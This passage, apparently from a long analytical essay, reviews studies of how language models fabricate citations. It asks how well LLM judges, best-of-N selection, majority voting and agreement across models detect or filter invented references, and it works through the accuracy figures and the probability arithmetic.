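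Results were much worse in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026), which asked 13 models with web search to classify 100 references, half of them valid and half invalid. Average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. Only ERNIE scored above 50%, and it did so by rejecting 88% of the valid references. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, although both had an implied r above 0.7 in *HALLMARK* without search.

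The references probably account for part of this difference. Xu and colleagues took theirs from an audit of published papers, so the invalid ones had already got past authors and reviewers. *HALLMARK*'s real references come from well-known conferences, and researchers made most of its bad ones by altering real references. But a judge that was only guessing should score near 50%, so something about the *GhostCite* references or the scoring must have pushed the models towards wrong answers. I would not take 38% as the normal accuracy of a judge with search, but it suggests that *HALLMARK*'s figures overstate how accurate the judges are.

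In Naboulsi's study, a judge with web search rechecked the citations that databases hadn't confirmed. Naboulsi labelled 50 citations by hand without seeing the pipeline's verdicts. Results from the databases alone matched those labels 46% of the time, while results from the full pipeline, including the judge, matched 96% of the time. The databases did badly partly because a missing record could mean either that the paper didn't exist or that the databases didn't contain it.

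The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because 44 of the 50 citations were real and a judge that called them all real would have scored 88%. Naboulsi therefore labelled another 150 citations, a larger share of which were fabricated. With the results weighted to reflect the full set of citations, the pipeline scored 71.9% on these, compared with 54.6% for calling everything real.

The judge mostly erred by calling real works fake. Of 60 citations it had labelled fabricated, 12 were real. Of 45 it had declared real after the databases failed to confirm them, 2 were fabricated. The databases tended to make the opposite error, and 8 of 20 citations they had confirmed were fabricated. When Naboulsi had the judge recheck 6,852 confirmed citations, it classed 26.8% of them as fabricated. One reason for the disagreement was that some identifiers led to a real paper other than the one cited.

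Databases are sometimes more reliable than this. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, a checker that used two databases was right for 97% of the citations it called existing and 88% of those it called fabricated, though it left many others unresolved. *CiteAudit* (2026) reports outperforming existing commercial and open-source checkers by splitting the work into extracting each citation's details, searching the web and scholarly databases, and making a final judgment.

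A flag is also more likely to be right when invented citations are common. Xu and colleagues ran the same database checker on model-generated references and on references in published papers. A manual check of 400 generated references it had flagged found that 392 were wrong or untraceable. In published papers, only 739 of the 2,530 references it flagged were invalid, and 1,301 were real papers it had failed to match. A selector works with generated drafts, so its flags should be right more often than those of a conference screening submissions.

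A judge's ability to check a citation also depends on which sources it can open. In the recheck, Naboulsi's judge was refused access to sources, such as publishers' sites, for at least 27% of the medical citations it couldn't resolve. For legal citations, the judge often stopped after one search, which may have confirmed that a case of that name existed but not that the rest of the citation was right.

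Naboulsi made all the hand labels in the study, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. Some labels depend on how fabrication is defined. For example, Naboulsi counted a real title with another paper's authors as a fabrication. In *HALLMARK*, the definition changes which method ranks first. If flags on real papers with wrong details count as false alarms, the rule-based checker does better alone than with a language model behind it.

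### Verdicts that change over time

A judge's verdicts can shift even when its instructions stay the same. Naboulsi's judge worked through the 31,980 unconfirmed citations in one long sequence:

| Position in the sequence | Judgments with no recorded checking | Labelled fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 16,500 | 1.6% | 36.9% |
| Next 7,500 | 12.9% | 49.1% |
| Last 7,980 | 1.1% | 49.8% |

The mix of models and questions hardly changed, so the judge must have changed. In the middle stretch it more often gave a verdict without checking anything. That problem then went away, but the share of citations it judged fabricated stayed high, and Naboulsi couldn't explain why. When the judge later re-examined 500 citations from the first two stretches with identical prompts, about one verdict in six changed. Naboulsi found no clear sign that the shift favoured any of the prompts being compared,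 though the re-examination was too small to rule it out.

*HALLMARK* found a similar change in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, which flagged 7.2% of real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Rewording the prompt had a larger effect, changing the same model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 points, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

When the choice is between two single references, such a shift is harmless if d and q rise by the same amount, because r stays the same. It matters more when drafts cite different numbers of papers. At Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate in May, a selector that rejects any draft with a flagged reference would wrongly reject 26% of drafts with four references, all real. At the September rate, it would wrongly reject 49%. It would never reject a draft that cites nothing. The selector could therefore start to favour drafts with fewer references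 even if nobody changed its instructions.

### Faults that the judge invents

A judge is a language model too, so it can fabricate its own findings. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted spelling mistakes, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 3 of 6 planted errors when it received one paper at a time and 18 of 30 in batches of three or seven. With 48 papers in batches of eight, it found 4 of 144.

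In the large batches it also reported errors that weren't in any of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". These resembled the absurd phrases the researchers had planted, such as "dolphin choir". Each invented finding came in the requested format, with a page number, a supposed quotation and an explanation, so a reader couldn't tell from the format that it was false.

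The experiment used one model, with one run for each batch size, and didn't test citations. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address, so Parekh and colleagues can't tell whether it had too much to read or failed to open the papers and made up a report. A selector that receives the drafts in its prompt might not fail in this way. But some selectors do read a lot at once, such as the BioASQ judge, which received up to 48 candidates together with the retrieved text.

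If a judge invents a fault in a clean draft, this affects selection in the same way as a false alarm. A system can catch some invented faults by searching the draft for the words that the judge claims to quote, and Parekh and colleagues recommend this check for every finding. It would have exposed the telepathic squirrel, but it wouldn't help if the judge correctly quoted a reference to a real zinc trial and then said that the trial didn't exist.

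## Whether models choose better than they write on the questions where they fabricate

A judge that spots invented references well on average can still fail on the questions where most of them occur. On well-studied topics, most drafts contain no invented references, so the judge has little to remove. Models probably invent the most when they lack information about the literature, and the judge may lack it too. The important question is therefore whether models choose better than they write in those cases.

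### Writing and choosing on one scale

Writing tests and judging tests are usually scored differently, which makes the two abilities hard to compare. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, scored both on the same drafts. A model answered each question several times, and the score of a randomly picked answer counted as its writing score. The same model then chose the answer it judged best, and that answer's score counted as its choosing score. The choosing score minus the writing score is what selection adds to a single answer. With two drafts, this difference is positive when the discrimination rate, measured for correct answers instead of clean ones, is above one half.

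The tests covered 14 models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4, on trivia, school mathematics, open-ended instructions and TruthfulQA. The trivia test is the most like recalling a reference, because the models had no documents to read. The table shows percentages for some of the models before and after choosing, and the average change across all 14.

| Model | Trivia | TruthfulQA | Mathematics |
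| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 | 9.2 → 8.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.2 → 56.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 | 44.0 → 46.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58.8 → 55.4 | 61.1 → 60.7 | 59.6 → 60.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 | 75.3 → 76.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 | 93.6 → 94.3 |
| Average change | −0.99 | +0.06 | −0.76 |

Choosing was significantly better than writing in only 2 of 56 comparisons, those for Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia. The average loss on trivia comes from Llama 2 7B, without which the average would be a gain of 0.2 points.

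These results are weaker evidence against selection than they may seem. Jiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis that choosing is no better than writing, and failing to reject it 54 times doesn't prove that it is true. The difference can also be small because a model's candidate answers to a question were often all right or all wrong, so choosing among them couldn't change the result.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers to each trivia question with correct answers to other questions, and the models then did much better at choosing an answer than at writing one. So the models could reject wrong answers that were unlike anything they would have written. The random errors in Kalai and colleagues' yes/no test may be easy to reject for the same reason.

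Giving Llama 2 models two or three times as many examples of good choices, or examples with written reasoning, still left the gain from choosing small or negative. Choosing raised scores on trivia and TruthfulQA by 4 to 6 points for two older models that learned to fill gaps in text instead of continuing it word by word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-word training may be part of the reason the other models gain little, but they warn that the two older models differ from the others in several ways.

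Model judges of that period may have relied on style. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), eight models judged pairs of answers to mathematics problems. They tended to favour the answer from the better model, even when that answer was wrong. Simple linguistic features, such as part-of-speech sequences, predicted 70% of their decisions.

### What reasoning models changed

Jiang and colleagues noticed that stronger models tended to gain more from choosing, but none of the models they tested had the long reasoning training of current ones. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gain is now large. The study used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning enabled, both to write draft answers and to rank them. On 16,278 multiple-choice questions, a random draft was correct 42.5% of the time, while the draft the model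 ranked first out of eight was correct 69.0% of the time.

The way the drafts were collected probably exaggerates the gain. Each prompt named one of the options for the model to consider, so that the answers would vary, though the model could choose another. This may have produced wrong drafts that the model wouldn't normally write and that a judge could easily reject.

With pools of two, the judge beat voting by 13.5 points. When two drafts disagree, voting just picks one at random. At most about half of all pairs can contain exactly one correct draft, so the judge must have picked the correct one in roughly three quarters of those pairs or more. That discrimination rate is much better than chance, even if the prompts made the task easier.

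Reasoning may also have increased the number of fabrications a selector faces. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models before and after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning traces, and the trained models hallucinated much more on three benchmarks. One measure was how often a model made false judgments, so the problem wasn't limited to writing. The paper attributes the increase to training that rewarded a correct final answer and ignored the steps leading to it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer training methods may have changed the result.

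### Where correct drafts are rare

Ji and colleagues also measured how the judge's ability varied with the question, using 15,336 questions on academic subjects, graduate-level science, medicine and puzzles such as murder mysteries. The model wrote at least 16 drafts for each question, each with an answer and reasons, and the share of correct drafts was its accuracy on that question. The judge then ranked eight anonymous drafts at a time.

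*Rank AUC* measures the judge's ability as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct draft above a randomly chosen wrong one from the same pool. A judge that ranks at random scores 0.5. Rank AUC is therefore a discrimination rate for correctness, but unlike the AUROC of Naboulsi's probe, it always compares answers to the same question.

On the questions where correct drafts were rarest, rank AUC was below 0.5, so the judge more often preferred the wrong draft. As correct drafts became more common, it rose along an S-shaped curve, which Ji and colleagues fitted with

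AUC(p) = 0.5 + A·σ(β[logit p − logit m]).

Here p is the share of correct drafts, A is the judge's greatest advantage over chance and β is the steepness of the curve. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, and logit p is ln(p/(1−p)). When p equals m, which was fitted at 14.7%, σ is one half, so the judge has half its greatest advantage. For example, a judge whose rank AUC levels off at 0.9 would prefer the correct draft 70% of the time on questions where about one draft in seven is correct. The formula can't go below 0.5, so the curve doesn't show how badly the judge did where p is lowest.

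The judge did badly because of the questions themselves, rather than because it saw so few correct drafts. When Ji and colleagues always showed it two correct drafts and six wrong ones, on 12,184 questions, the curve hardly changed, and m was 12.2%. The questions that the model rarely gets right also seem to lead it to wrong answers with convincing reasons.

| Questions | Correct drafts needed for half the judge's advantage (m) |
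| --- | --- |
| Four benchmarks | 14.7% |
| Same benchmarks, always two correct drafts and six wrong | 12.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 28.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, open answers | 36.9% |

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. Its open-answer version most resembles a request for references, because it gives no options to choose from. The judge also needed more correct drafts on it than on any other test. That result is based on 811 questions. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's in 120 of 124 cases.

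The pattern depends on the model that writes the drafts. When Mimo v2.5 wrote them with its reasoning turned off, the DeepSeek judge's rank AUC barely varied with the share of correct drafts. Without reasoning, Mimo may often have defended whichever option the prompt named, which would make the share of correct drafts a poor measure of how hard the question was. A vote among 16 of these drafts was right 20.3% of the time, while the judge's first choice was right 57.7%. A judge can therefore improve accuracy a lot when it reasons better than the writer.

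### Combining the judge with a vote

Ji and colleagues then compared several rules on the same 81,390 pools of eight drafts:

| Rule | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One random draft | 42.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.8% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.0% |
| Vote weighted by the judge's ranking | about 70.9% |

In the weighted vote, drafts that the judge ranks higher count for more, so the judge can overturn a majority only when its ranking clearly favours the minority. One version gives the eight drafts weights of 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. Suppose two drafts are correct and the other six give the same wrong answer. If the judge ranks the correct drafts first and second, they win by 113 to 91, although they would lose a plain vote six to two. If it ranks them first and fourth, they lose by 89 to 115.

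The judge's first choice beat a plain vote by 6.0 points on questions where fewer than one draft in eight was correct. This is consistent with the below-chance ranking, because a vote almost never selects an answer that rare, so a judge can beat it and still do no better than a random draft. For fabrication, the comparison that matters is with the random draft. Where more than 62.5% of drafts were correct, though not all, the judge did 3.2 points worse than the vote.

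In an experiment on 2,450 medical questions, Ji and colleagues let the models consult each other before a judge decided. In the open committee, five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered, read each other's answers and revised their own. The judge then read both the original and revised answers. In the evidence board, software pooled the evidence from five answers without showing which answer each piece supported.

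| Method | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to one answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 39.9% | 1.0 |
| Vote among five | 41.1% | 5.0 |
| Evidence board | 41.9% | 6.1 |
| Open committee | 42.2% | 10.7 |

At least one of the first five answers was correct on about 55% of the questions, but the open committee achieved only about 15% of the possible gain over a single answer. When the most common first answer was wrong but another was right, the committee returned the most common answer 73% of the time and the evidence board 60%. In a separate test, having five models talk for six rounds used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as one answer and brought no consistent improvement. Ranking independent drafts worked better. On questions from the same medical benchmark, the judge's first choice from eight drafts beat a vote by 7.9 points, though the prompts for those drafts were different.

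### From wrong answers to invented references

None of these questions asked for a source, so applying the results to fabrication is an inference. If judges rank references as they rank answers, selection should help most where models know the literature fairly well, and should help little or may even do harm where almost every draft contains a fabrication. The two-candidate formula implies that selection removes a smaller share of fabrications when they are common, and Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the discrimination rate may also fall on those questions.

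Suppose half of a system's questions are familiar and half are obscure. On the familiar ones, 10% of drafts contain a fabrication and the judge has a discrimination rate of 0.9. On the obscure ones, 90% of drafts contain a fabrication and the discrimination rate is 0.45. Choosing between two independent drafts lowers the fabrication rate on familiar questions from 10% to 2.8% but raises it on obscure ones from 90% to 90.9%. The overall rate falls from 50% to 46.9%. A test that reported only this average would miss the slight increase on obscure questions, which account for 97% of the remaining fabrications.

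One of Ji and colleagues' tests suggests that a judge may miss invented references. In 713 pools where correct drafts were in the minority, the judge had a rank AUC of 0.684 when it saw each answer with its reasons. This fell to 0.482 when they attached the reasons to answers they didn't belong to. The judge evidently relied on how well the reasons fitted the conclusion, and an invented trial would fit it too.

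The inference could fail because a draft that admits not knowing something can avoid fabrication without being correct. In the main experiments, every draft had to pick an option, so none could admit this. On an obscure question, drafts that admit it might be common even though correct answers are rare. A judge that favoured those drafts could lower fabrication on questions that neither it nor the writer could answer.

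### Good average scores and poor choices

Most tests of judges pool answers to many questions, which can make a judge look better at selection than it is. For example, suppose two of the nurse's questions have four drafts each. One draft contains a fabrication on the well-studied question, and three do on the obscure question. A judge that responds only to how obscure a topic is gives every draft 80 points on the first question and 40 on the second. If we pick a clean draft and a fabricated draft at random from all eight, the clean one scores higher 75% of the time, counting ties as half. But within each question all four drafts have the same score, so the judge's discrimination rate is one half and selecting by its scores is no better than picking a draft at random.

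*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a standard reward model for biographies and plot summaries greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar subjects. This is a serious problem when the scores are used to withhold low-scoring answers. It need not affect a choice between two biographies of the same person, because their order stays the same if both are overrated by the same amount.

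*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that the problem is common in practice. Its simplest example has four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector returns the first. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system must pick at random, for an average quality of about 0.74. The same judge could still distinguish easy questions from hard ones very well, and so have a good average score.

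His main test used 5,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the gain over a random choice that a perfect selector would have. This percentage is the selector quality s in Maryanskyy and colleagues' model.

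Ties explain part of the failure. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores 67% of the time. When it compared two answers directly, ties became rare, and it achieved 61% of the possible gain from choosing between two, up from 21%. But in smaller tests with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, for both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini.

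Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge did worse within a prompt than across prompts, but even the weakest did better than chance, and GPT-5.2 still achieved most of the possible gain. Poor selection is therefore a risk to test for, but these results don't show that it is inevitable.

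The choice of candidates can also make a judge look better than it is. The main test left out a deliberately bad answer to each prompt. Including it raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible gain from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the other four answers. At the other extreme, Landesberg tested the usual best-of-N setup, with four drafts from one model. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had a correlation of 0.70 across all the answers but achieved only 2% of the possible gain. That test had 24 prompts, so the 2% is very uncertain.

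These scores mostly measure general quality, so a judge could be better or worse at avoiding fabrication than they suggest. A check on mathematics problems with definite right answers gave a similar result, 30% of the possible gain.

Judges with high overall accuracy can have the same weakness. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges that decided whether answers were correct were about 96% accurate overall, but only 60% to 70% accurate on ambiguous items. With the shortest prompt, 359 of the judges' 406 errors were on these items. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well such a judge would choose from a pool of mainly close calls.

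### Questions that the judge can't answer

In Ji and colleagues' main experiment, the same model wrote and judged the answers, so the judge did worst on the questions it usually answered wrongly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a related pattern when judges assess other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it also gave. It underestimated stronger models because it couldn't credit their correct answers to questions it got wrong. The overestimates were especially large for models from the judge's own provider or family.

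Part of this pattern was unavoidable, because the study marked the other models against the judge's own answers. An answer that differed from the judge's could never count as correct, but a judge that reads the reasoning in a draft may change its answer. The shared errors are a real problem for selection, because a judge that would itself have invented "Zinc supplementation and cold duration in night-shift nurses" will probably accept that title in a draft.

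Judging is also hard when an answer depends on recall. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) had Gemini 1.0 Pro answer factual questions without documents, and 28% of its answers were right. Of the answers the best judge accepted, 34% were right. These figures imply that the judge accepted about 79% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a judge choosing between one right and one wrong answer would pick the right one about 60% of the time. The models are old, and Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer judges may do better.

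A specialised detector may do better than a prompted judge. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that estimates the chance of an error at each word or part of a word. The test used mathematics problems that GPT-4o-mini had at first answered wrongly. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten new solutions to each problem, and the detector chose the one with the lowest average chance of error. Its choice was right 31.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for a majority vote, while a perfect selector would have been right 56.4% of the time. The detector found some correct minority answers but missed many more. Mathematics is also a subject where an error can show in the text.

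### Counting fabrications in the same pool

The direct test is to compare the number of fabrications in a random draft with the number in the draft a selector picks from the same pool. A limited search of preprints found no such experiment.

The closest study is *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), which kept the drafts fixed and changed only the model that combined them. That model seems to have merged the drafts instead of returning one, so the study tests synthesis rather than choice. The drafts came from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama as the aggregator, every type of hallucination became less common. For example, contradictions of fact fell from 0.148 to 0.044 per claim.

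The improvement disappears against a better baseline, GPT-5.4-mini working alone, which had 0.042 contradictions per claim, about the same as the combined system. The rates of what the paper calls fabrication were 0.106 for the system and 0.110 for GPT-5.4-mini alone. GPT-5.4-mini may simply have ignored most of the content of the weak drafts. When the roles were reversed and Llama 3.2 3B merged drafts from GPT-5.4-mini, the rate of contradictions was low (0.031 per claim on one set of medical questions). Hallucination was high only when the weak model both wrote and merged the drafts, and adding more agents made little difference.

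This result supports the view that, at least for synthesis, the pool of candidates and the rule for combining them determine whether fabrication rises or falls. It doesn't show whether a judge that has to return one draft would pick one with fewer fabrications than a random pick would have. Naser also reports that the share of real citations rose from 16.5% to 95.6%, but he used no judge and kept only citations that at least three models agreed on.

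Naboulsi's data could be used for the missing experiment, since twelve model versions answered the same questions and their citations are already labeled, though imperfectly. Researchers could have a judge choose one of the twelve answers to each question, then compare how often its choices contain a fabrication with the average for all twelve. They could also group the questions by how many answers have no fabrications, to test whether the judge does worst where such answers are rarest. Ji and colleagues found this pattern for correct answers.

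## Whether agreement between models shows that a source exists

When a judge doesn't recognise a title, the system can still check whether other models name the same paper. A real paper appears in databases, abstracts and other papers' reference lists, so several models may have learned about it. If each model invents different papers, a title that two models both name is probably real. But if models tend to invent the same papers, agreement makes an invented paper look real.

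### Three models that invent one time in five

Suppose three models each invent a source on 20% of questions. If they do so independently, all three invent one on 0.8% of questions (0.2³).

Now suppose a shared cause is behind half of each model's inventions. On 10% of questions, perhaps because nobody has studied the topic, all three models invent a source. On the other 90%, each invents one independently with a probability of one ninth, which keeps its overall rate at 20%. All three now invent a source on

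0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%

of questions, almost 13 times as many as before.

That would be the lowest fabrication rate for a selector that has to return one of the three answers. A rule that requires all three models to agree can have a lower rate, because it accepts an invented source only if they all invent the same one. If they always invent different titles, the rule accepts no fabrications. If they invent the same title in a quarter of the cases with a shared cause, it accepts a fabrication on 2.5% of all questions.

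The share of unanimous sources that are invented depends on how often the models agree on a real one. If they agree on a real source for 40% of questions and an invented one for 2.5%, about 6% of the unanimous sources are invented. On an obscure topic, they might agree on a real source only 2% of the time. If they still agree on an invented one 2.5% of the time, more than half of the unanimous sources are invented.

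### References that several models name

Naser's audit of ten models provides the most direct evidence. He asked the models for literature on 101 topics in engineering, medicine, climate science and AI, and counted how many named each title in response to the same prompt.

| Models naming the title | Titles matched to a real paper |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 92.1% |
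| 5 or more | 97% |

Repetition by a single model indicated that a source was real about as well as agreement between two models did. Only 28.6% of the titles that a model gave in one of three runs of the same prompt matched a real paper, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in two or three runs. Naser concludes that invented citations vary from run to run while real ones recur.

The contrast is probably smaller than the table suggests, because some unmatched titles belong to real papers. Of the unmatched citations, 58.3% narrowly missed the threshold for a match, and 71 of 75 such near misses were real when a model with web search checked them. If one model garbles a real title, the garbled version counts as an unmatched title that only one model named. So the 16.5% is too low as an estimate of how many of these papers exist, and agreement partly just filters out garbled titles.

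The same problem makes shared inventions look more common than they are. Among titles that at least three models named, 4.4% had no match. If near misses are as common among these unmatched titles as among unmatched citations in general, only about 2% of all the titles in this group are inventions.

Agreement could also look more reliable than it is because some of Naser's prompts supplied a list of real papers and asked the model to pick five, and the counts of agreement may include these answers. Models would then agree on real papers because they had read the same list. This could also explain why his overall unmatched rate is lower than his rates for both recent and foundational work. The main result could still hold. Even if half the titles with three or more votes came from the lists, the other half would have matched 91.2% of the time.

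### Asking a model who wrote its reference

A system can also test a reference by questioning the model that produced it. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, compared two ways of doing this. They had six models each suggest 1,000 titles on computer science topics and used a search engine to label each one as real or invented. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and GPT-3 invented 73.6%.

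In the direct test, they asked the model ten times whether the title existed and took the share of "yes" answers as its score. The indirect test had two steps:

1. They asked the model in three separate sessions who had written the work.
2. The same model compared the author lists in pairs and estimated how much they overlapped. The average overlap was the title's score.

The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses can easily both say "yes" to a false suggestion, but they are unlikely to invent the same detailed description. In one example, a model confirmed twice that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but named different authors each time it was asked who wrote it.

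For GPT-4, a random real title scored higher than a random invented one about 88% of the time with the indirect test and 89% with the best direct question. The indirect test worked better than direct questions for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two gave the best results. None of the tests worked well for the two smaller Llama 2 models or GPT-3. According to Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, indirect questions reduce the share of invented references among those a system keeps by 20–30%.

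The indirect test can fail when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real "Introduction to Operations Research". Similarly, a model might credit every invented zinc trial to the best-known researcher in the field.

The test can also reject a real paper if the model can reproduce the title but not the authors. This may be common, since models tested by Topaz and colleagues often listed invented coauthors for real papers. Agrawal and colleagues describe their methods as only partially reliable and too expensive to be practical, though the models they tested are now old.

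### Votes across several models

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) describes *consortium voting*, a method that combines repetition with agreement between models. It collects about 40 answers to a question, an equal number from each model in a team. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing and returns the answer from the largest group.

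The sizes of the groups also provide a measure of uncertainty, called *entropy*:

−Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all 40 answers agree, the entropy is zero. If they split equally into four groups, it is 1.39. High entropy suggests that the models are guessing, so the system can treat the answer as a likely hallucination. But if every model names the same invented trial, the entropy is zero and the system is as confident as it can be.

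Till and colleagues drew their teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 sets of questions, covering reasoning, general knowledge and common misconceptions. They compared each team with its individual members, each of which could vote alone using the full 40 answers. The 586 teams of strong and evenly matched models were on average 3.7% more accurate than their median member and 1.3% more accurate than their best one, which they beat in 92% of cases.

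These results measure hallucination only indirectly, through accuracy, and the answers were all numbers or multiple-choice options. For references, the system would have to hold a separate vote on each title.

Other studies disagree about how much voting helps. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across models to choose among 12 answers from one strong model. This method beat every other selector except an oracle on all the benchmarks with room to improve, and it equalled the oracle on one set of competition mathematics problems. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy on five benchmarks, even when it cost 25 times as much as a single answer.

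The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so wrong answers tend to differ. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied questions that have no convenient way to check the answer, where a popular misconception can lead several models to the same mistake. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to be another version of their study, reports that the models often made the same mistakes.

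Like facts, references have to be recalled. But the number of possible titles is almost unlimited, so models that invent references can easily invent different ones, and Naser's results suggest that they usually do.

### Errors that models share

A model can also repeat a wrong answer because it strongly favours that answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from GPT-4.1 family models, with 50 answers per question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, its answer was wrong in 28% of the cases with that level of agreement.

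Ding then checked whether three Claude models, which come from a different company, made the same mistakes as GPT-4.1 on 46 of the questions. The last column shows an estimate of how often two models would choose the same wrong option by chance, given how often each chooses each letter.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by coincidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
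| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The numbers are small, and the result for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. The answer key also seems to be wrong for some questions, so the models may have agreed on the right answer to those.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an older and larger comparison, found the same tendency. It included 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, each with nine wrong options. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular wrong option. The actual share varied roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, which implies an average of about 61%.

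Multiple-choice questions make this kind of agreement more likely because they offer only a few wrong answers. Legal citations can be wrong in more ways, but still far fewer than paper titles can. The Saudi data-protection law in Alrajeh's benchmark has 43 articles, and her three models cited it wrongly 82 times. They wrongly cited Article 13 twelve times and Article 7 ten times, compared with about twice per article if the mistakes had been spread evenly. These two articles came up on many unrelated questions, including some that had no correct article.

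Her counts combine the three models, so they don't show how often two models gave the same wrong article for the same question. But if the models' wrong answers are concentrated on a few articles, two models are more likely to give the same one. Articles 13 and 7 also exist, so agreement on either could correctly show that the article is real and still mislead a reader about what it says.

Asking the models how sure they were wouldn't have caught these mistakes. The citations that Alrajeh counts as fabricated, most of which were real but wrong articles, had a mean stated confidence of 0.91, and 91% of them had a confidence of at least 0.8. The mean for correct responses was 0.95. Rejecting answers below a confidence cutoff would therefore either keep most of the bad citations or lose most of the good ones.

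Models from different companies also share preferences about which papers to cite. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, eleven models from three companies chose up to ten papers from each list of 30. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers had replaced the authors' names, changed the years and hidden the citation counts. The correlation between two models' preferences averaged 0.77 to 0.83 within a company and 0.63 to 0.70 between companies. Eight human experts, one of whom did most of the work, showed no comparable shared preference on the same lists.

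Models that prefer the same kind of title might also invent similar ones. The experiment couldn't test this, because every paper on the lists was real. It does show that two models' judgments of a paper's importance aren't independent, even when the models come from different companies.

### What agreement discards

A rule that keeps only shared references also removes real papers that only one model lists. Suppose three models each give the nurse ten references. All three list the same four well-known trials. Each also lists two obscure but real trials and four invented ones that the others don't list. Keeping only the shared references removes all 12 invented papers, but also 6 of the 10 real ones. Those six could include the paper the nurse most needs, such as the only trial in night workers.

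Naser's data suggest that the losses would be large. For most pairs of models, both named 15–25% of the titles that either one named. If the two lists are equally long, requiring both models to agree keeps only about 26–40% of each list. Many of the discarded titles are invented, but at least 16.5% of the titles that only one model named were real.

The losses would also fall mainly on lesser-known papers. The papers that Naser's models cited correctly were already well known, with a median of 359 to about 1,130 citations depending on the model, while typical papers in those fields had 50 to 100. Requiring agreement would probably narrow the selection further toward well-known papers.

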